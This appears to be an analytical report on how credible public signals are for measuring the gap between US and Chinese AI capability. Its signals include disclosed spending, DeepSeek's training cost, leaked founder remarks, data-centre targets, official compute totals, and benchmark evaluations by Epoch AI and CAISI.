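*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) uses the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing, bind nobody and can't be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such statements are sometimes credible, but not always. They are most credible when speaker and listener want the same thing, which, as Fearon argued, is rarely true of rival governments. A claim to have a "world-leading model" is cheap talk. A figure for chip purchases in audited accounts is better evidence because it can be checked and the company can be punished if it is false.

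### Who can punish a false figure

| Discloser | Who can punish a false figure | Who gains from a high figure | Who gains from a low figure or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US company | Securities regulator, shareholders, prosecutors | Managers and shareholders, if investors reward growth | Managers, if investors fear overspending |
| Private US laboratory | Investors and prosecutors, mainly when it sells shares | Founders raising money | The laboratory, if rules apply above a size limit |
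| Chinese company listed in Hong Kong or New York | Regulators there and in China, shareholders | Managers and shareholders | The company, if US officials are watching its chip purchases |
| Private Chinese company | Its investors and Chinese authorities | Founders raising money or seeking customers | The company and its chip suppliers |
| Ministry or local government | Senior officials | Officials with targets to meet | Officials who want to hide a weakness or a military use |

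The chief executive and finance chief of a listed US company must personally certify its accounts. US law gives the company more protection from liability for forecasts, if it labels them as such and warns of the risks. Microsoft's reported capital spending therefore has stronger legal backing than its forecast for next year.

Private US companies publish far less, but it is still illegal for them to lie to investors. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors in Theranos, her private blood-testing company. Stating on a podcast how many chips a laboratory owns carries much less legal risk than stating the same number in an offer of shares. Regulation can also give laboratories a reason to disclose less. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer near that threshold had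 little reason to publish a high estimate of its training compute.

Chinese companies with foreign listings also face penalties for false reporting. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain that traded on Nasdaq, invented more than $300 million of sales in 2019, lost its listing and agreed to pay a $180 million penalty. But foreign regulators find it harder to investigate in China, where companies need official approval to hand over many documents. Accounts from Tencent or MiniMax are therefore much better evidence than a press release, though somewhat harder to verify than Google's.

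ByteDance has no public shareholders to mislead, and outsiders have no obvious way to challenge its token total, though its private investors probably see better figures. DeepSeek was in a similar position until 2026, when it began raising money from outside investors, who have a reason to prefer large numbers. US export controls still made it safer for DeepSeek to report small ones.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

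The training cost that alarmed Nvidia's investors in January 2025 came from a technical report that DeepSeek (2024) had published the month before. It gave the number of hours for which Nvidia H800 chips had worked on its V3 model, and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
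| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments to the model's answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said in the same report that the total left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of developing the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3. The $2 rent was an assumption, since DeepSeek ran the main training on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The total covers only what it would cost to rent chips for the successful run if someone already knew exactly what to do.

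Many readers compared DeepSeek's reported cost with the much larger budgets of whole American companies. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts considered DeepSeek's claims misleading or untrue. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips that it could not discuss because of export controls. Wang had framed AI as a race that the United States had to win, so he, like DeepSeek, was not a neutral source.

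heise online's *DeepSeek* offered a simpler explanation for Wang's number. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access, through its parent company High-Flyer, to 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 weaker H20s and 10,000 older A100s. The first three types share one chip design and add up to 50,000. With an H20 counted as 0.15 of an H100 and an A100 as about a third, the whole stock comes to roughly 28,000 H100e, a little over half of what Wang's claim implied. Some of it was bought openly: SemiAnalysis dates High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 A100s to 2021, before the export restrictions.

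The $5.6 million figure is consistent with a large stock of chips, because one run on 2,048 chips for less than two months would have left most of them free for other work. Allen also distinguished the final run from DeepSeek's other work in testimony to the US House science committee, where he pointed to the hundreds of experiments that came before it. He saw some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency showed export controls had failed, but rejected the claim that developers no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. Sam Winter-Levy argued in a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion that DeepSeek could achieve far more with more computing power, the lack of which its chief executive had called the main obstacle.

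Researchers can check the number of hours without trusting DeepSeek. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. A rougher check uses the rule that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

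Over the 2.664 million chip-hours of main training, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is around a third of an H800's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, or a sixth with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for much of the work, and both fractions are believable.

Corvino nevertheless multiplied DeepSeek's reported hours by 1.5, to about 4.2 million, when he estimated China's demand for chips. He believes Chinese laboratories have strong incentives to minimise the computing they disclose, because a low figure makes them look efficient and hides their need for chips from export-control officials. The factor of 1.5 is his judgement, and the speed check cannot show whether it is right. With 50% more hours, the chips would have run at just under a quarter of their maximum 16-bit speed, which is also plausible. With ten times the reported hours, they would have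 run at about 3%, so the check does make a gross understatement unlikely.

The adjustment has little effect on Corvino's result. Without it, the number of chips he assigns to training would fall by at most a third, which would lower his minimum for China's installed stock by less than 8%.

### The leaked remarks of 2026

In late July 2026 a transcript of a long private meeting between Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, and investors spread online. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reported that institutions that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine and dated the meeting to May. DeepSeek did not reply to the reporters' questions. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but its sources said that DeepSeek had suspended a new funding round partly because the reports had frustrated Liang (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after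 viral posts*). The company had hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan. It could have denied a fake transcript without suspending the round, so its reaction is further evidence that the transcript is at least broadly accurate.

Liang Wenfeng said China trails the United States in AI, but the details of his remarks are less certain. 凤凰网 summarised his position as about 20,000 H100-class chips, a twentieth of the Americans' computing power and a lag of 12 to 18 months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gave the lag as six to 18 months. Liang attributed nearly every difference between the two countries, including talent and the quality of models, to computing resources. He said that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting chips for research.

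Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) treated the shortage of computing power as the transcript's main lesson. Liang had a reason to emphasise the shortage, because he was asking investors for money that would partly buy more computing capacity, and money can fix a shortage of chips more easily than a shortage of ideas. His account still deserves some weight, because a founder raising money would normally prefer not to admit being a year behind, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output and of China's largest data centres also suggest a shortage.

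According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said that those companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". In February, a senior US official had told Reuters that DeepSeek trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). An official who wants tighter controls benefits from such a story, while Liang's company could be harmed by it, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek has some restricted chips, though not of how many.

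ChinaTalk also thought that Liang had shaped some remarks for his audience. Liang said the government would not give DeepSeek "a cent" if it failed, which ChinaTalk interpreted as a promise to manage money carefully. The state AI fund nevertheless backed DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June, the month after the meeting. Whoever leaked the transcript also had a motive, and ChinaTalk asked which attendees might have wanted to undermine Liang's plans.

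Cunningham tested Liang's reported claim that the 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. The answer depends on the work:

| What the chips are doing | Ascend chips per GB300 | GB300s equivalent to 16,000 Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Holding and moving data in memory | About 2 | About 8,000 |
| Answering requests | 3 to 5 | 3,200 to 5,300 |
| Training a leading model | 8 to 10 | 1,600 to 2,000 |

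Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for answering requests but greatly overrates Huawei's chips for training. Cunningham concluded that the 16,000 chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of the adjustment after a model's main training. He found no proof that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for the main training of its V4 model, although Reuters had reported that the chips did some of the "training", a word that covers several stages.

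In the transcript, Liang also told investors that even doubling prices would make little difference to how many tokens customers used. DeepSeek publicly explained its August price rise as a way to allocate resources, but a company that expects such steady demand has a reason to charge more whether or not it is short of chips.

### What had been promised and what was running

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, replied within hours that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was wrong. Both men had a stake in the dispute, so the data centres that get built are better evidence of the spending than either statement.

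Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, seven months before the announcement, which therefore gave a new name to an existing project. By the end of September 2025, two buildings there were running, with a capacity of about 200 MW. OpenAI then counted nearly 7 GW of planned capacity toward its full target of 10 GW.

The Chinese data centre company VNET, which is listed on Nasdaq, has the same target but a later deadline:

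| | Stargate | VNET |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Deadline | January 2029 | 2036 |
| Capacity running | About 200 MW in Abilene (September 2025) | 221 MW in Ulanqab (2026) |
| Running capacity as a share of the target | 2% | 2% |

VNET's other sites may also count towards its target, so the 2% is a minimum. Stargate had reached 2% after eight months of its 48, or 17% of the time. Large data centres take more than a year to build and then open in big blocks, so the low figure does not show that Stargate was failing. But an analyst who treated the announced plan for 7 GW as running capacity would have overestimated Stargate's contribution to American computing power by a factor of 35.

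Announcements of this kind can also serve a purpose before construction begins. A large target may attract lenders, persuade suppliers to expand, or discourage a rival from building in the same place. Some of these effects make the target easier to reach, so a company or government can announce it for strategic reasons and still intend to meet it.

### How far to trust official statistics

Ministries do not answer to shareholders, and local officials may win promotion by reporting growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), by the University of Chicago economist Luis Martínez, measured the effect of such incentives by comparing countries' reported economic growth with changes in their night-time light, which satellites record independently of governments. If two countries' lights brighten equally but the less democratic one consistently reports more growth,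 exaggeration is one possible explanation.

Martínez estimated from data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, an autocracy whose economy grew by 4% would report 5.4%. The overstatement was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. For example, he found little sign of it in poor countries that could lose cheap foreign loans by appearing richer. This pattern is hard to explain by differences in lighting alone.

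The main objection is that an economy's output and its light can grow at different rates. A new steelworks and a new software company may add equally to output but not to light, and autocracies may build different things from democracies. Martínez controlled for many such differences but could not rule out all of them. The older satellites also recorded bright city centres poorly. The estimate for autocracies is an average, so it does not give the error for any one country.

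Studies of China itself disagree about whether official figures overstate growth. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin also used night-time light in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), and concluded that the official figures may be too low. Wei Chen and colleagues used tax records in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), and found that official growth was nearly two percentage points a year too high after 2008. They traced the error to local governments, whose figures the national statistics office had corrected less successfully than before. AI figures could have the same problem, because local officials also report computing power and may gain from reporting a large number.

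Democratic governments also have incentives to publish favorable figures. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Journalists and economists could object openly, which makes it harder to falsify American figures unnoticed, but statistical agencies can still come under political pressure.

### Two totals for the same month

Two official bodies published different totals for China's AI computing power as of the end of June 2026. The industry ministry gave 2,185 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a million trillion operations a second), 177% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 EFLOPS, 50.9% more than at the end of 2025.

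The totals differ by about 10%, which may be due to rounding or to counting different facilities. Mixing them distorts growth rates. The institute's figures imply 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and growth of 51% over the next six months. Using the ministry's total for June instead lowers that growth to 37%. It also raises the increase in reported tokens per unit of computing power over the same period from 3.3-fold to 3.6-fold.

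Number format matters far more than the 10% gap. A chip can store each number in its calculations with 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits). Shorter numbers are less precise but let the chip do more operations a second. Manufacturers sometimes also advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the operations. Neither official total came with a number format, so each could represent very different numbers of chips:

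| Format | Speed of one H100 | H100s in 2,185 EFLOPS | H100s in 2,400 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 trillion operations a second | 33 million | 36 million |
| 16-bit | About 1,000 trillion | 2.2 million | 2.4 million |
| 8-bit | About 2,000 trillion | 1.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 8-bit, sparse | About 4,000 trillion | 0.5 million | 0.6 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible in practice, because it would give China more AI computing power than Epoch AI estimates for the whole world. The other readings are all possible, and a mixture of them could explain the gap between the two bodies' figures. For example, the same chips would produce both figures if the ministry counted everything at 16-bit speed and the institute counted chips that make up a tenth of the ministry's total at their 8-bit speed.

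The format also affects comparisons between chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C does not directly support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses for training, although DeepSeek has run trained models on the chip by converting them to another 8-bit format. A total based on 8-bit speeds therefore depends on whether officials count the second format.

This uncertainty is larger than the exaggeration that Martínez found. If the ministry had overstated the past year's growth in computing power by 35%, the true growth would have been 131% instead of 177%, and the June total about 1,820 EFLOPS instead of 2,185, an error of 17%. By comparison, the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers changes the implied number of chips by a factor of two. Publishing the number format and a list of chip types would therefore make the total more useful than auditing the sum would.

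## Testing the signals against measured capability

Two organisations publish direct measurements of how far China's best models trail America's: Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Both give models large sets of problems, combine the results into one score per model and convert the difference between countries into months. Analysts can use these results to check the conclusions they would have drawn from the commercial signals.

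### Epoch AI's capability index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the strongest models all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which allows examiners to compare students who sat different papers:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

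A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available benchmark results. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026, at 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

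Epoch AI measures China's lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding how long ago the best American score was last no higher. It counts scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. At the end of that period, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the best Chinese score, 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so China was about eight months behind.

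The lag in months is sensitive to small differences in score. Half a point more would have put Qwen3-Max level with o3 and cut the lag by about two months, and Epoch AI's interval for the model ran from 140 to 153. Those 13 points equal almost a year of progress, since Epoch AI reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For models without step-by-step reasoning, the rate was six points a year. A seven-month lag therefore equals about eight points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one, so a country can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

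### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and also found a lag of about eight months. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, weighted each field equally, and applied a simpler version of the same statistical method. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. The table shows some of the results.

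| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro came close to the American models on the public tests and fell far behind on the other two. DeepSeek's technical report used different benchmarks, on which V4 Pro roughly matched two-month-old American models. The choice of tests therefore changed the measured lag from two months to eight. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

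On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI's results have weaknesses too. It estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks. It also gave every model the same basic software for working as an agent, which may have lowered the scores of models that work better with their developers' own tools. CAISI is part of the US government, which regards China as a rival. When it published an evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary said that it proved "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, and it reported a result that did little to support the Commerce Secretary's message,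 that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in tests by Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted the American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who concluded that China had caught up.

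Others saw a smaller change. The newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four. He noted that Moonshot's benchmark scores came from K3's most expensive setting, which usually used far more tokens than Fable or Sol did in similar tests.

Government testers then examined K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This was a small, preliminary set of tests in one field, and the testers did not estimate how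 far K3 lags overall.

The published estimates for 2026 cover different groups of models and different skills:

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models, five fields, April | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, all fields, from January | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) and the best closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
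| Barry | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, cybersecurity, autumn | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, and the last figure from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these comparisons are a fair substitute for comparing countries. CAISI's use of non-public tests may partly explain why it found a lag of eight months and Epoch AI found four.

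Many news reports give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Rogelberg (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that China had nearly closed the gap in Arena scores. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives that gap as 2.7% in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) later put it at around 3%. Arena's scores come from people's votes, and their zero point is arbitrary. If the leading model scored 1,500, a gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The scores also reflect which answers people like, which may have little to do with how well models do hard tasks that voters can't check.

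### The signals beside the gap

The next table shows the signals from earlier sections beside the measured gap. For early 2025, the gap is based on DeepSeek's R1. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, above OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months before R1, and below o1, released one month before R1. Four months is also the smallest gap that Epoch AI reports.

| Measure | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Summer or autumn 2026 | Compared with the gap |
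|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's lag in capability | About 4 months | About 8 months | 6 to 7 months (cybersecurity only) | |
| Capex, four US hyperscalers to Tencent | No figure | 62 to 1 | 18 to 1 | Same direction in 2026, but a far larger change |
| Chip stock, US to China | 7.7 to 1 | No figure | 7.2 to 1 | Barely moved |
| Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens | As low as 1.2% | Nearly 30% in some weeks | At least 53% | Against it in 2025; spread of use |
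| China's reported tokens a day | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 175 or 500 trillion | Against it in 2025; spread of use |
| Revenue, Anthropic to Zhipu and MiniMax | No figure | 26 to 1 | 36 to 1 | Against it in 2026, if the gap narrowed |

Several of these ratios cover only part of each country, so their change over time is more informative than their level. For the third quarter of each year, the capex row uses Fitzgerald's total for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta and 智东西's figures for Tencent. The revenue row uses recognized revenue for 2025, partly inferred from Anthropic's losses, and Huxiu's annualized figures for the summer of 2026. The earlier usage shares come from OpenRouter's own study and the latest one from Yicai Global. The token totals come from Chinese officials and state media.

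In 2025, China's token total and its share of OpenRouter both rose steeply, while the gap in capability roughly doubled. An analyst who relied on usage figures would have concluded that China was catching up. Usage can also understate capability. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in late 2025, but a month later it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, according to CAISI.

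Revenue was no better as a guide to the capability of individual developers. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was around $300 million in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by NDTV. A month later, the company released the strongest open-weight model. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then more than 200 times Moonshot's, a far larger gap than the one between the two companies' models on any measure.

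The money ratios depend heavily on which funds the analyst counts. CIW reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1 that excludes Chinese state funds. The fall in the capex ratio from 62 to 18 mostly reflects Tencent's sudden increase in spending, which came too late to have much effect on the models of autumn 2026.

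Stocks of AI chips match measured capability best over the long run, since both show a lasting American lead. The two ratios in the table come from different methods, so the small fall between them is not evidence that the lead shrank. *US vs China* quotes an Epoch AI count from March 2025 of 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China. That count covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI clusters by performance. The later ratio comes from Bogaart and colleagues, who report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

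An analyst can even turn the chip ratio into a predicted lag. Suppose both countries' compute grows at the same rate, both improve their algorithms at the same rate and each uses the same share of its chips for its best model. Then the country with less compute reaches the other's present level after:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly gain from algorithms)

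New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If algorithms add a further factor of 3 a year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the cost of running models, a ratio of 7.2 implies a lag of 12 months. A factor of 2 implies 15 months, and a factor of 6 implies nine. The measured lag of around eight months is shorter than all of these, perhaps because Chinese developers learn from American ones or concentrate more of their chips on their best models. The predicted lag is roughly the right size, but an analyst could not have used it to foresee that the gap would double in 2025.

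Three dates give only two changes to match, which is too few to establish a correlation. A signal that rose or fell at random would have a one-in-four chance of matching the direction of both changes, and with five such signals, the chance that at least one matched both would be 76%. Having two countries adds little, because every ratio combines them into a single series. Most of the figures also grew throughout the period, and any two quantities that grow steadily will appear related.

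### When three estimates count as one

Combining signals helps only if their errors are independent. If *n* estimates each have a typical error of *s*, and the errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average is:

error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)

Suppose three estimates of a country's chip stock are each typically wrong by 30%. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 17%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error is still about 28%, and if all three estimates make the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it.

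When estimates share an error, the cause is often a shared assumption. In a hypothetical case, an analyst estimates how many AI chips a country has installed. Electricity use, token volume and rental revenue each give a rough count of the chips in use. To include idle chips, the analyst divides each count by an assumed utilization of 50%, ignoring the electricity that idle chips draw. If the true utilization is different, all three estimates are off by the same factor.

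| Starting figure | Busy chips (H100e) | Installed, at 50% utilization | Installed, at 25% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 GW of power, at 2 kW per chip | 1.1 million | 2.2 million | 4.4 million |
| 240 trillion tokens a day, at 10 million per chip-hour | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 4.0 million |
| $15.8 billion of yearly rent, at $2 per chip-hour | 0.9 million | 1.8 million | 3.6 million |

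The three estimates of the number of installed chips fall within 10% of 2 million if utilization is 50%, and they agree just as closely on 4 million if it is 25%. Their agreement therefore supports only the claim that about 1 million chips are busy. They count as one estimate of the installed total, because an error in the assumed utilization would throw all three off by the same factor. A count of delivered chips would add independent evidence, since it doesn't depend on utilization. If that count came to 3 million, the analyst would have good reason to lower the utilization estimate from 50% to about a third.

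Corvino's estimate of China's chip stock had this weakness, since its agreement with Zakaria's count depended on a guess that 20% of chips were operating. The capability measurements also share errors, because Epoch AI and CAISI fit similar statistical models to benchmark scores. Their agreement on eight months is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

### What the signals miss

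Companies may have much better models than the ones they sell. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). Such a model has no price or paying customers and does not appear on OpenRouter. CAISI's comparison also covers only released models. If American developers hold their best models back for five months and Chinese developers for two, a Chinese lag of eight months in released models means a lag of 11 months in the best models each side has.

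A secret state project would also not show up in prices, revenue or usage figures. It would still need chips and electricity, but perhaps too little of either to notice. A project with 50,000 H100e would use less than 2% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for China, which is far less than the uncertainty in that estimate.

Better algorithms are even harder to detect from spending, because a developer that finds a way to train the same model with a third of the computation can use it without buying anything. Spending might even fall as capability rises.

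Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which can give a developer abilities that its own chips and research would not have produced. It can make the signals misleading, because a Chinese company that pays for an American rival's answers adds to American revenue and token counts while improving its own model. Mowshowitz thinks that K3 is "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain its weak results in the hacking tests. The gains also depend on continued access to the stronger model. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

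China's national figures also miss the compute that its companies rent abroad and the chips smuggled into the country. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At $16,000 per H100e, about 190,000 H100e would be recorded in the wrong country.

### How governments and think tanks use these figures

CAISI publishes some commercial figures alongside its test results. Its 2025 evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI treats these as separate findings, so being cheap or popular doesn't raise a model's capability score.

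*Red Lines* (CNAS, 2026), which Huxiu carried in Chinese translation, also separates capability from adoption. It uses benchmarks to judge capability and puts China three to 12 months behind. To explain why Chinese models are spreading around the world, it cites OpenRouter prices, which are up to 17 times as high for American models as for comparable Chinese ones. CNAS also wants the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Commercial figures would arrive too late for that assessment, because quarterly accounts take months and usage rankings take a week or more to settle.

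### When to rely on the signals

The best argument for relying on these signals is that very large training runs are hard to hide. Liang said that matching the size of the largest American models would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips. If each used 1.5 kW, as the older 910C does at Horinger, the cluster would need 300 MW of IT power, more than Epoch AI found running at Horinger, Ulanqab or Wuhu. Suppliers would have to deliver the chips, lenders would have to finance them and a grid company would have to connect the cluster. These organisations keep separate records for different reasons, so their errors are more likely to be independent. A developer could divide the work between several sites but would still have to buy the chips.

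This argument applies best to questions about inputs and upper limits. The signals can help a government judge whether an announced cluster exists, whether a rival is building much faster than before, or whether it could train a far larger model next year. Usage figures suit other questions, such as how widely businesses have adopted a country's models.

The main argument against using spending as a signal of capability is that the capability a dollar buys changes too quickly. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If the cost of training a model to a fixed standard fell by three-quarters each year, a model that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $6 million in 2026, and a government that still watched for $100 million projects would miss it.

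That objection is decisive for questions about who has the best model today, how many months separate two countries or whether a particular model is dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Spending on that scale is too small to show up in national figures, so a government could discover this ability only by testing the model.
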